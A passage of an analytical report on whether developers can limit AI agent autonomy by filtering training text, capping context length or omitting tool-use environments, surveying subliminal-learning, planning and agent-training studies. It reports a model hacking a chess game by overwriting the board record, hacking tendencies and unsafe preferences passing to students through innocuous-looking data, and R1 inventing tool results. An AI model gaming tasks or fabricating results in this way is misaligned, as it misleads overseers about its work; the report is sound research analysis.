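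Reasoning traces are harder to judge than agent transcripts. In February Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers. Claude has had agent training, so its written reasoning may include habits such as listing subgoals or checking intermediate results, and a model trained on that reasoning could learn those habits without seeing any tool calls. Nobody appears to have measured how much autonomous skill a model gains this way. The closest evidence comes from experiments on text that looks even more harmless.

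### Skill hidden in unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can pick up a trait from its teacher through training data that doesn't mention the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, for instance by telling it that it loves owls, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the numbers. The student then named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before. The effect doesn't require a large number of examples. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) replicated it with cats and other preferences using 10,000 filtered samples, and measured it with fifty free-form questions.

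In the 2025 experiments, the preference passed from teacher to student when both came from the same base model, but not when, for example, a GPT-4.1 teacher wrote numbers for a Qwen student. Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. If the teacher is a slightly altered copy of the student, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs pushes the student's weights in a direction aligned with the alteration, even when the outputs are unrelated to that change. This explanation depends on a shared starting point, which GPT-4.1 and Qwen lack.

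Later work has weakened the condition. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining (2026)* varied the starting weights, the order and content of the pretraining data, and the models' size and architecture, and found that transfer doesn't require teacher and student to share any of these. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization (2026)* reports that transfer between different models is possible when the teacher answers a semantically broad set of queries, though it remains most consistent within one model family. These results mostly concern simple preferences, which are very different from the ability to run a project.

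In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher model's skills pass to a student trained on its outputs, always using the same base model for both. They fine-tuned a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions, with anything about spelling or counting removed. A student trained on the answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the untuned model's answers to the same instructions stayed at 26.6%. When they confined the weight changes in both teacher and student to the attention layers, which determine how a model draws on earlier tokens, the student reached 59.8% and the teacher 95.2%.

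The letter-counting experiment improved a skill the student already had, though weakly. To test a new skill, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a function that cannot have appeared in any pretraining corpus. After 50,000 examples, the teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs. The teacher then wrote 250,000 continuations of word lists and 10,000 answers to general instructions, without digits or words related to the task. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position explained 38% of the variation, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. A student trained on the text alone explained none, though it learned to reply in the right format of four numbers.

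Text that a developer collects from the web or buys from a vendor usually arrives without the writer's token probabilities, so on this evidence it is unlikely to teach a model a wholly new skill. But agent skill is probably more like letter counting, because a frontier model will already have some of it from manuals and discussions of how people do their jobs. Harmless-looking text written by an agentic teacher might strengthen that skill.

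In the experiment closest to autonomous work, Dubiński and colleagues had models play a chess engine that they could beat only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the record of the board. They pushed a teacher model towards hacking by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations, had it write 100,000 number sequences and trained students on them. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%, while the original model tried in 10.9%. Students trained on numbers from an unaltered or randomly altered teacher hacked in at most 7.3%. The original model already hacked sometimes, so the students mainly inherited a stronger inclination to do so. None of the experiments tested whether a student can inherit the ability to keep track of a task over hundreds of steps.

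Similar transfer also occurs when the training data are agent trajectories. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation (2026)* reports that a student model can inherit behavioural preferences that were never explicit in the trajectories it trained on. A developer who keeps a few agent trajectories because they look safe may therefore also pass on preferences that the trajectories don't show.

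Researchers also dispute whether the effect would appear in full-scale training. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact (2026)* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Dubiński and colleagues trained all their student models with LoRA. If LoRA is the cause, the effect may be weaker in pretraining, which updates every weight.

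The risk arises when a company generates data for its restricted model with an agentic version of the same base model. Whatever the cause, a simple precaution would be to generate the data with a version that has had no agent training. In the letter-counting experiment, the student's performance did not change with that substitution.

### How much planning a model gets from its corpus

Even a perfect filter would help little if reinforcement learning could build long-horizon planning from nothing. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (July 2026), Men, Jin and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested where planning comes from. They could not inspect the training corpora of existing models, so they trained a model from scratch on a synthetic corpus. The tasks resemble a crafting game. The model receives an inventory of materials and must make a target item through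 a chain of combinations, following recipes it learned in training. Short tasks take one to five steps, middle ones six to eight, and long ones nine or more.

The table gives the share of tasks the model solved at least once in eight attempts. The percentages in the first column are fractions of the available trajectories of each length.

| Trajectories in the training corpus | Short tasks | Middle tasks | Long tasks |
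|---|---|---|---|
| All short | 93% | 1% | 0% |
| All short, 5% of middle | 94% | 52% | 1% |
| All short and middle, 5% of long | 91% | 47% | 11% |
| All short and middle, 50% of long | 99% | 90% | 79% |

A model that had mastered the individual steps could not chain them together until it had seen longer chains. In the first row, the model still succeeds at short tasks but fails at long ones, which is the result a developer restricting autonomy would want. But training on 5% of the middle-length trajectories restored success on about half of the middle-length tasks, so a filter that misses one transcript in twenty might not achieve much. The first 5% of long trajectories restored success on only 11% of the long tasks.

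Men and colleagues then compared two ways of training the model further: reinforcement learning with a single reward for final success, and on-policy distillation, in which the student attempts a task and a teacher supplies its own probabilities for every token the student writes. When the corpus contained only good planning, neither method changed the average success rate by more than two percentage points. When half the planning styles in the corpus were hasty and poor, reinforcement learning on short tasks raised average success from 26% to 36%, whereas distillation raised it to 43%. When two thirds of the styles were poor, reinforcement learning on long tasks lowered average success from 15% to 14%, whereas distillation on the same tasks raised it to 34%.

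They think reinforcement learning mostly selects among ways of planning that the corpus already contains. In their view, it changes the weights too little to add task-specific knowledge, such as an unfamiliar recipe, so they recommend adding that by supervised fine-tuning. On long tasks, a single reward at the end also credits the bad steps in a successful run and penalizes the good steps in a failed one. If their interpretation holds for large models, keeping good examples of long plans out of the corpus would make later agent training much less effective.

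The model from the half-poor corpus completed under 1% of its attempts at long tasks, so it would have looked incapable of them. After distillation on short tasks alone, it completed about 12%. This result should worry a developer who relies on keeping agent transcripts out of the training text. Men and colleagues point out that a near-zero score does not prove that a model lacks the ability, since it may know successful plans but rarely produce them.

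The study uses an invented world with clean rules, and it merges pretraining and mid-training into one corpus. A real corpus contains many long plans not written by agents, such as recipes, repair manuals and the history of a software project. So the 0% in the first row probably overstates the effect filtering could have on a frontier model.

### What a filter can safely remove

The best-measured precedent for filtering concerns biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dual-use topics relevant to biological weapons and pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. A list of technical terms flagged suspicious documents, and a trained classifier then reviewed them. The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000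 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat text, more than ten times what models protected only after pretraining could withstand.

By the standard of the three verdicts, that comes close to suppression without damage. Agent skill is a less promising target for two reasons. First, dangerous biology has its own vocabulary, and a model can do without the subject in nearly every other field, whereas acting over many steps is a procedure that draws on knowledge from everywhere. Second, the paper found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, and an agent's scaffold puts information in the prompt all the time.

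That finding is a strong reason to keep tool documentation in the training text. Removing manuals for programming libraries and command-line programs would probably make the model worse at writing code and weaken its reasoning, and anyone building an agent could easily undo the restriction by pasting the relevant manual into the context.

Filtering out debugging and planning text poses a different problem, because it would also remove explicit reasoning. A programmer's account of tracking down a fault contains hypotheses, tests and abandoned guesses, and so does a mathematician's account of a failed proof. Men and colleagues found that a model that wrote out how each action would change the situation outperformed one that chose actions directly, by 43 points on long tasks and 7 points on short ones, using the same eight-attempt measure. Their model was trained to reason this way from the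 start, so the experiment does not show what removing such text from a general corpus would do. It does suggest that explicit reasoning about consequences helps more with long plans than with short ones, but a developer who wants a strong reasoner needs to keep that reasoning in the training text.

Machine-generated transcripts are the best candidates for removal. They are recognisable because commands alternate with outputs, often in a fixed format set by the scaffold. In the Nvidia records, for instance, every step has a structured reply with fields for analysis, plan and commands. Reasoning models did without this material until recently, so removing it should do little harm.

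Even here, classification errors add up at scale. Suppose a corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains 10 billion tokens of agent transcripts, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everything else. It misses 500 million tokens of transcripts and discards about 100 billion tokens of other text. The wrongly flagged documents would tend to be those that most resemble transcripts, such as terminal tutorials and bug reports, which are useful for reasoning about code. A second classifier that uses more compute could recover many of them, as in the biology pipeline. The remaining transcripts would make up one token in 20,000, far below the 5% in the crafting game, and no experiment has measured whether a model would still learn anything from them at that level.

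A transcript filter is therefore worth having mainly because it takes few resources and leaves reasoning intact. It is unlikely to suppress autonomy by itself, because someone with enough agent trajectories can add the missing skill later by fine-tuning. The Qwen3 models began at 2.5% to 4% on Terminal-Bench, about as low as a filter could be expected to leave them, and fine-tuning on fewer than half a million trajectories from a public teacher model raised the largest to 27%.

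## Limiting how much context the model is trained to use

A developer could leave the training text unchanged and instead limit how much of it the model learns to handle at once. Skipping the later stage of training on longer passages might leave the model with a context window of 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 English words. An agent's record of commands and replies would soon exceed that window, but so would a long chain of thought.

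### How a model learns to use a long context

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, need a signal that marks each token's position. The usual one is RoPE (rotary position embedding), which groups the numbers representing a token into pairs and rotates pair i by the angle mθ_i, where m is the token's position and θ_i is a fixed speed for that pair. Fast pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens and slow pairs distant parts of the text. In a short passage, the slowest pairs turn through only a small part of a circle. In longer text they reach angles that did not occur in training, which *MrRoPE* (2026) identifies as the cause of failure beyond the training length.

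A common fix, YaRN, makes the slow pairs turn even more slowly and leaves the fast ones unchanged. If a developer stretches the context window sixteenfold, a slow pair that used to turn 90 degrees over 8,192 tokens now takes 131,072 tokens to do so. The developer then continues training on long text for a while.

That stage is short. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes extending a 12-billion-parameter coding model from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. Its scores on RULER, a long-context benchmark, came within about one percentage point of their final values after about 30 billion training tokens, or 0.3% of the 10.65 trillion used in pretraining. A version that kept the original rotation speeds collapsed on texts longer than 32,000 tokens. The long examples came partly from agent records. The rest included so many long reasoning traces that they were pushing the model towards reasoning-style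 output, so the developers removed some of them. The text used to train a model to use a long window therefore consists largely of agent work and reasoning, the two things a developer with this goal wants to separate.

Reinforcement learning with long outputs gives the model further practice at using long context. In the usual setup, the model attends to the question and all its earlier reasoning when it produces each new token, so the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the length. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, estimate that training a small model to reason for roughly 95,000 tokens on average would take 27 months on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

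### Thoughts and actions in the same window

The table gives average token counts per problem. The first two rows come from *Not All Thoughts Need HBM* (2026), the third from Aghajohari and colleagues, and the last two from *SWE-bench Science* (2026), a benchmark of repairs to scientific software.

| Work | Model | Tokens written | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 7-billion-parameter model | 1,422 | the question |
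| Hardest problems in a competition set | 7-billion-parameter model | 3,800 (limit 4,096) | the question |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length | 42,000 | the question |
| Repairs to scientific software | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43,750 | 3.86 million |
| Repairs to scientific software | DeepSeek-V4-flash | 128,430 | 4.84 million |

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about as much per repair as the small model wrote per competition problem, but the two tasks differ in how much the model reads. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that agentic coding used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round code reasoning task, mainly because the scaffold feeds the whole history back to the model at every round.

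The token totals in the millions therefore overstate the context window an agent needs. If an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol called the model 100 times per task, a number I assume for illustration, and its context grew steadily, the last call would have about 77,000 tokens in context. Any plausible number of calls would require a window far larger than 8,192 tokens, and so would a 42,000-token chain of thought. On these figures, a context cap low enough to stop the agent would also prevent long reasoning.

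### Whether a reasoner must see its whole chain of thought

The argument fails if a model can write a long chain of reasoning without keeping all of it in context. Aghajohari and colleagues tested this with a method called Delethink. The model writes up to 8,000 tokens. The training environment then deletes everything except the question, the first hundred tokens (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens, and the model continues. Each later chunk adds up to 4,000 tokens, so five chunks allow 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens. Only the final answer earns reward, so the model learns to write down what it will need before each deletion.

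On competition mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way matched or beat one trained with all 24,000 tokens in view. A model allowed only 8,000 tokens in total scored 5.5% lower. So on these problems, the model needed to write a long output but did not need to have all of it in view.

Larger models can reason with limited context to some extent without special training. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B solved 161 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when limited to a 16,000-token window, and 159 when it could see its whole chain of reasoning. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models that could see only the question and a recent stretch of their reasoning, less than a tenth as long as the average chain. The models kept at least 90% of their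 accuracy on school mathematics and at least 80% on competition mathematics, but as little as 65% on GPQA-Diamond.

Two other results suggest that limiting context can hurt reasoning more than this. The 7-billion-parameter model in the table solved six of 50 hard competition problems (12%) with its full chain available, and none when the system evicted earlier tokens from memory. With eviction, every answer ran to the length limit without reaching a conclusion. Six problems is a small number, but eviction also failed badly on easier problems with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The outcome probably depends on what gets deleted, since Delethink always keeps the question and an unbroken stretch of recent reasoning. *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking* (2025) reports that open reasoning models able to use 128,000 tokens generally beat those limited to 32,000 on mathematics tests, but these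 are different models and may differ in much besides context length.

Nadgir and colleagues also explain why training on short examples may not keep a model's reasoning short. If each step depends only on the recent text, a model that learns the individual steps can join them into chains longer than any it has seen. Small transformers trained on artificial sequences did this. The crafting-game models of Men and colleagues, trained on short tasks, could not complete long ones. The difference may be that any valid next step would do in the artificial sequences, whereas the crafting game required steps that led to a distant target.

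### Proofs, codebases and scientific papers

Delethink works only when the question is short compared with the window, because the question stays in the window throughout. A competition problem takes a few lines, but a question about a large codebase or a scientific paper may take tens of thousands of tokens before any reasoning starts.

When the source material is long, a short context window hurts a model that answers once, without tools, more than it hurts an agent. That model needs all the relevant material in its prompt, while an agent can open one file at a time and take notes. An example published with KLong, an agent trained to reproduce research papers, shows it reading an 863-line paper in pages of 50 lines. An agent with an 8,192-token window could still work through such a paper this way, but a model with the same window and only one prompt could not take in the whole paper.

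Working in a long codebase also requires connecting code in distant files. The training text for Mellum 2 includes related files from the same project placed one after another, so that the model learns to link code over realistic distances. Even agents with long context windows struggle to make these links. In *SWE-bench Science*, 21 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 71 classified errors were repairs that looked right locally but did not cover or fit the rest of the system.

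Proofs fall in between, because the statement is short but a hard proof accumulates intermediate results. *LEAP* (2026) tested a system that writes formal proofs and stores proved lemmas where every branch of the attempt can reuse them. With shared lemmas, the system solved 83.3% of the basic problems, up from 73.3% without them, and 56.7% of the advanced ones, up from 40.0%. For research-level mathematics, *RMA* (2026) compared agents with the same model and context budget. An agent that kept nothing between rounds of work scored 2.6, one that kept only the previous round scored 4.8, and one that kept full records scored 8.5. A geometry agent described in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) solved 44 of 50 Olympiad problems, but only 23 without context compression.

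A short context window therefore does limited harm to a model's proofs if the system around the model keeps good records. But such a system also supports long tasks in general, so a developer who builds one to make up for the short window has also built much of what an agent needs.

### How agents work in a short window

In the simplest method, the scaffold replaces tool output older than a set number of turns with a placeholder and keeps the agent's own reasoning and actions. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) found this as efficient as having a language model summarise the history. But *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a case in which removing 38.4% of the tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and rereading it.

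Another method is to summarise and restart. In *ReSum* (2025), a search agent summarises its history when the context nears the limit, then continues from the summary alone. The researchers split each run at the summaries and train on every segment using a reward based on the run's final outcome, so the model learns to work from its own summaries. *ReSum* (2026), a different method with the same name, uses reinforcement learning to teach reasoning models to summarise their chains of thought periodically.

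*Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes two systems, IterResearch and MEM1, in which the agent rebuilds its state at every turn. The agent reads its previous summary and its latest action and result, then writes an updated summary and its next action. As long as the summary stays short, the agent needs only a small context window, however many turns the task takes.

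An agent can also keep its notes in files. The survey by Chen and colleagues includes Git Context Controller, which saves versions of an agent's context as programmers save versions of code, so the agent can return to an earlier one. In programming tasks the code itself is also a record, because an agent that has lost its history can open the files and see what it has written.

These methods reduce performance less than one might expect. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), Sun, Lu and colleagues trained an agent to open a separate branch for each subtask and keep only a short summary when the branch ends. It matched or beat ordinary agents on research and software tasks while using a tenth of the active context.

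A customer who can only send prompts to a short-window model could still add a summariser, because this doesn't require retraining the model. *SUMONE* (2026) presents a separate 2-billion-parameter summariser that works with different agents without adaptation. On a search benchmark, it cut the agent's cumulative input by more than 70%, while the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell by 0.04.

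### KLong

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for tasks that don't fit in its context window. They started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and gave it general fine-tuning in coding, mathematics and search. They tested it on PaperBench, in which an agent has up to 12 hours to write code that reproduces a research paper and a judge model grades the code against a detailed rubric.

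For training data, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet attempt thousands of similar tasks and kept the better attempts. Each record was too long for the context window, so they split it into overlapping pieces. Every piece began with the task description and the agent's reading of the paper, followed by a stretch of later work. The model learned to predict the actions in each piece, so it practised working in the middle of a long project with the task description available but much of the history missing.

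In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, training on complete attempts was impractical because one could take over 12 hours. Liu and colleagues therefore stopped every attempt at a time limit, which they raised from two hours to four and then six as training progressed. The judge graded whatever code existed at the cutoff, and all pieces of an attempt shared in its grade.

| Stage of training | PaperBench score |
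|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 38.63 |
| Fine-tuning on split records | 55.92 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.29 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.65 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.59 |

Fine-tuning on the split records produced more than 70% of the total gain. It also raised the average number of turns per task from 115 to 733 and the running time from 1.5 hours to 8.9. The training did not lengthen the context window, so the model worked on tasks for much longer without being able to see more at once.

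The gains from reinforcement learning barely carried over to other work. The final model solved 314 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while the fine-tuned model solved 304. It also solved 8 of 48 hard terminal tasks, up from 7, and 23 of 300 on a security benchmark, up from 15. These comparisons don't measure the effect of the split records, which may have transferred better. KLong also began as an ordinary open model, so its results don't show how well the recipe would work on a model that had never trained on long text.

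### More room does not make an agent persistent

Giving an agent more of its history can lower its performance, which suggests that the size of the context window may not be the main limit on agents. In *RMA*, the mathematics agent scored 3.4 with its complete records, 5.7 when they were simply cut to fit the context budget, and 8.5 when the records relevant to each operation were selected. Chen and colleagues note that models use information in the middle of a long context less reliably than information at either end.

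Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on the same software problems. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files, which means much of the extra context recorded an agent repeating work. Long-context training lets a model read such a history, but the model also has to learn when to stop, what to write down and how to tell that an approach has failed.

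### A restriction that mostly damages reasoning

Judged by the three criteria, a cap on context harms performance and at best delays autonomy. The harm is greatest for questions about codebases and scientific papers, because a model without tools has to read these whole to answer. Limiting the length of the chain of thought as well would reduce accuracy in mathematics.

The delay would probably be short. Anyone with the weights could repeat Mellum 2's extension stage, and other methods need less training. *AdaRoPE* (2026) extended two small models from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens by tuning only their position settings on as few as 100 samples, and scored better than YaRN on long-context tasks. *MrRoPE* extends the window with no training. These results come from open models far smaller than a frontier model. No published experiment appears to have withheld long-context training from a frontier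 model, made a serious attempt to recover the ability, and then measured the model's time horizon.

A developer could make the window so small that even good summaries would not fit. But when Aghajohari and colleagues cut Delethink's window from 8,000 tokens to 2,000, the model's accuracy in mathematics also fell.

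## Leaving out tool-use and computer-use environments

A developer can choose what a model practises during reinforcement learning (RL) without changing its context window. The most direct way to keep the model from learning agent skills is to leave out the environments that teach them. An environment is the simulated setting of an RL task, made up of the actions the model can take, the responses it receives and the check that assigns the reward.

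### What a model practises in each environment

*Environments as Scaffold* (Yuan, Jin and Cao, 2026) defines an environment by its possible goals, a state that the model cannot fully see, the allowed actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward. At each step, the model sees the goal, the latest observation and the history, then writes an action. The whole episode earns one reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. A mathematics problem also fits this definition, but it has only one step. The model gives an answer, a check compares it with the correct one, and the episode ends before the model sees the result of its action.

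In a terminal environment, the developer starts a small simulated computer with a fault, such as a web server that returns an error. The model enters a command to read the server's log, receives the log as text, edits a settings file, restarts the server and requests the page to see whether it loads. When the model signals that it has finished, a script requests the page and assigns the reward. The model has to work out which of many possible commands will reveal the fault, whereas a mathematics problem includes all the information needed to solve it.

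A code repository environment contains a real software project and a bug report. The model searches the files, edits some of them and runs the project's tests. The reward depends on separate, hidden tests that check that the bug is fixed and nothing else broke. The first fix often fails, and the error message helps show why, so the model practises recovering from its own mistakes.

In a browser environment, the model uses a copy of a website, such as a shop, by clicking links and typing into forms. If the goal is to put the cheapest black kettle in the basket, a script checks the basket at the end. Most of each page is irrelevant to the task and some clicks do nothing, so the model has to read each result instead of assuming that its action worked. Computer-use environments are similar but simulate a desktop, and the model usually receives a picture of the screen and replies with mouse positions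 and key presses. If the task is to export a spreadsheet and attach it to a draft email, no message confirms that the whole job is done, so the model must decide when to stop.

Sometimes the right decision is not to start a task. Yuan and colleagues' tests include requests that leave out essential information and requests for which no suitable tool exists. One of their training methods improved a small model on most tasks but lowered its score on the requests with missing information from 41% to 34%. They suspect that the model had become too inclined to act on whatever cues it received.

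GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares several attempts by the model at the same task. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes every token that the model wrote in a successful attempt more likely, including those in bad steps. It skips the text that the environment sent back, so the model does not learn to predict that text, whereas it would in pretraining on transcripts.

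If all eight attempts at a task fail, every score is zero and the weights don't change. Yuan and colleagues treat this as the main obstacle to teaching agents long tasks by RL. It helps a developer who wants to withhold the skill, because a model that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from. To overcome the obstacle, Yuan and colleagues use an environment that gives hints, mostly early in training. In a simulated science experiment, the environment may tell a model that is wasting steps in a classroom to enter the laboratory.

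Small models learned quickly even without the hints. In the science simulation, where an episode lasted at most 15 steps, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model succeeded at 3.9% of tasks before training and 28.9% after 200 GRPO updates in the standard environment. Its average across the simulation and four sets of multi-turn tool tasks rose from 23.6% to 41.0%. With hints, the average after training was 44.3%, and the best combination of algorithm and hints reached 47.8%. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a reasoning model nearly sixty times as large, averaged 35.1% without this training. The trained models' figures are somewhat inflated because Yuan and colleagues tested every five updates and recorded the highest score, but the gains are too large for this to explain them.

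### o1 and R1 as natural experiments

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, came close to what a developer would get by leaving these environments out. Both had extensive reasoning training, and R1 trained mainly on tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek's paper on R1 says that the model improved little at software engineering because the company had not used RL extensively there, since checking each attempt took too long.

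METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model that DeepSeek had released less than a month earlier. R1 led by 30 and 38 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and Codeforces, which test short programming problems. It led by 7 and 3 points on SWE-bench Verified and Aider-Polyglot, which are closer to everyday software work. On METR's own tasks, which require a model to work through a command line, R1 had a 50% time horizon of about 35 minutes and V3 had one of about 33 minutes.

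If better reasoning makes each step more reliable, that 6% increase is surprisingly small. METR's staff read R1's runs and found failures that had little to do with the difficulty of the tasks. R1 sometimes called a tool in its chain of thought and then invented the result. It sent no command, or several, when METR asked for exactly one. It repeatedly failed to debug its own code, and METR thought it might have done better by starting again. It also could not shorten its thinking when told that its token budget was nearly gone. Tool-use and computer-use environments teach the skills R1 lacked in these runs: choosing an action, reading the result, recovering from an error and knowing when to stop.

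R1 was also weak at longer tasks. METR tested it on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that people work on for eight hours. With 16 hours per problem, R1 did about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile, and about as well as o1 did in one hour.

The o1 comparison gives less support to the idea that reasoning training doesn't affect autonomy. METR found a much larger gap between GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier chat model, and o1-preview than between V3 and R1. R1 did slightly better than o1-preview overall. OpenAI never published the tasks it trained o1 on, so outsiders can't tell whether reasoning training alone made o1 a better agent or whether it also had some practice with tools.

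Both companies soon added agent training. In February 2025, less than five months after o1-preview, OpenAI released deep research, a product built on a version of o3 trained with RL to browse the web. In April, seven months after o1-preview, it released o3 and o4-mini and said it had used RL to teach the two models when and how to use tools. On METR's older tasks, o3 had a time horizon of about an hour and a half, compared with about 39 minutes for o1. DeepSeek added tool calling to R1 in May 2025, four months after the model's release. In August, seven months after R1, it released V3.1, which had further training for tool use and multi-step work.

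DeepSeek's own figures for the May version of R1 and for V3.1 show how unevenly the scores moved.

| Test | R1, May 2025 version | V3.1, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 87.5% | 88.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate science | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Terminal-Bench, terminal tasks | 5.7% | 31.3% |

The mathematics and science scores barely changed, while the terminal score rose more than fivefold. V3.1 got its two agent scores in a mode that skips the long chain of thought, so its new ability did not come from more thinking at each step. The March 2025 version of V3, which does not write long chains of thought, also beat the May version of R1 on Terminal-Bench, by 13.3% to 5.7%. So a developer can have a strong reasoner that is a poor agent, as DeepSeek did for about half a year. DeepSeek then removed most of the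 weakness without any loss of reasoning, so in this comparison it amounts to a delay in agent ability.

### What confounds these comparisons

R1 did not support tool calls in a standard format when METR tested it, so METR had it write commands inside marked blocks of text. METR also removed R1's earlier chains of thought from the history. Less than a week of such adjustments noticeably improved its results on practice tasks, and METR expected more to help further. It also speculated that basic training for agent work could raise R1's performance significantly. Part of the gap between R1's reasoning and its autonomy may therefore come from an unfamiliar format that a short course of fine-tuning would fix. Someone testing a deliberately restricted model would also have trouble telling a lack of ability from an unfamiliar format.

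METR's measurement is also coarse. It used 76 tasks, few of which take people more than four hours, and it excluded runs that failed because of server errors. A difference of two minutes between R1 and V3 could easily be noise. V3 was itself a respectable agent for its time. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) rated it level with the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and below o1.

The later models changed in other ways besides gaining tools. OpenAI said that o3 used about ten times as much training compute as o1. DeepSeek trained V3.1's base model on 840 billion more tokens to extend its context, which could have helped an agent regardless of what environments it was later trained in. No developer has published two versions of a frontier model that differ only in whether the RL stage included tools. The controlled experiments by Yuan and colleagues isolate the effect of the environments,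 but with small models and episodes of a few steps.

### What tools add to reasoning

A model without tools has to do arithmetic in its chain of thought, recall facts from its weights and judge a program without running it. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 88.9% on AIME 2025 without tools and 98.4% with a Python interpreter. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a short program can often find one by checking every case. OpenAI warned against comparing its AIME results with tools to those of models without them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects, Python and web browsing together raised o3's score from about 20% to 25%.

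Training with an interpreter can also be more efficient than training on text alone. *ReTool* (Feng et al., 2025) taught a 32-billion-parameter model to run code while reasoning. After 400 RL updates, the model solved 67% of AIME problems, whereas a version trained only on text solved 40% after 1,080 updates. The tool-using model was first fine-tuned on worked examples containing code, which may explain part of its lead.

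Some of this gain is better calculation, but if a model sets up the right equation and makes an arithmetic mistake, the user can run the calculation separately. Proofs need tools less. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing proofs in ordinary language without tools. Neither company said whether the models had trained with tools beforehand, so the result shows only that a model can do very hard mathematics without using tools while it answers.

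Leaving out these environments does more harm when reasoning depends on facts the model cannot work out. A chemist who asks which of three published syntheses gives the best yield needs a model that can look the papers up or read them in its prompt. Programming is an intermediate case. According to METR, R1 could sometimes write a correct program of medium length in one go when it understood the question, but it could not fix programs that failed.

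### Software tasks without the agent loop

If practice on real software improves a model's general reasoning, leaving out repository environments would weaken more than its coding. The best-known evidence is *SWE-RL* (2025), by Wei and colleagues at Meta, which trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on changes that programmers had made to public software projects. The model read a problem description and the relevant files, reasoned, and wrote a proposed change. The reward was the textual similarity between that change and the programmers' actual change, with a penalty for output in the wrong format.

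The trained model solved 41% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. It also improved on five kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on, including mathematics, understanding what a piece of code does and general language questions. A version trained on the same material with supervised fine-tuning got worse on average. So RL on software seems to help reasoning more broadly, at least for a model of that size that had not already had extensive reasoning training.

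In *SWE-RL*, the model answered in a single turn during training, without running commands or seeing test results, so its training resembled a mathematics problem more than a repository environment. At test time the model also named the files that probably needed changing, but a fixed pipeline prompted it for each answer and chose among its many proposed repairs. This is encouraging for a developer who wants the reasoning benefit without the agent loop. The reward is based on similarity to the original change, so a correct change that looks different earns little. Running the project's tests on the finished answer would fix that without letting the model see the results.

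*Self-play SWE-RL* (December 2025), by much of the same team, dropped the restriction. Its model worked inside real codebases with tools, learned both to insert bugs and to repair them, and gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. The main results concern software repair, so they don't show whether the agent loop helps with mathematics or science. DeepSeek's flat scores on AIME and GPQA suggest that the loop adds little to a model that already reasons well.

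Training a model on software tasks that it completes in a single answer may still make it easier to turn into an agent. Moonshot trained Kimi-Dev partly on single-answer code-repair tasks because it saw them as preparation for agent work.

### Three versions of the exclusion

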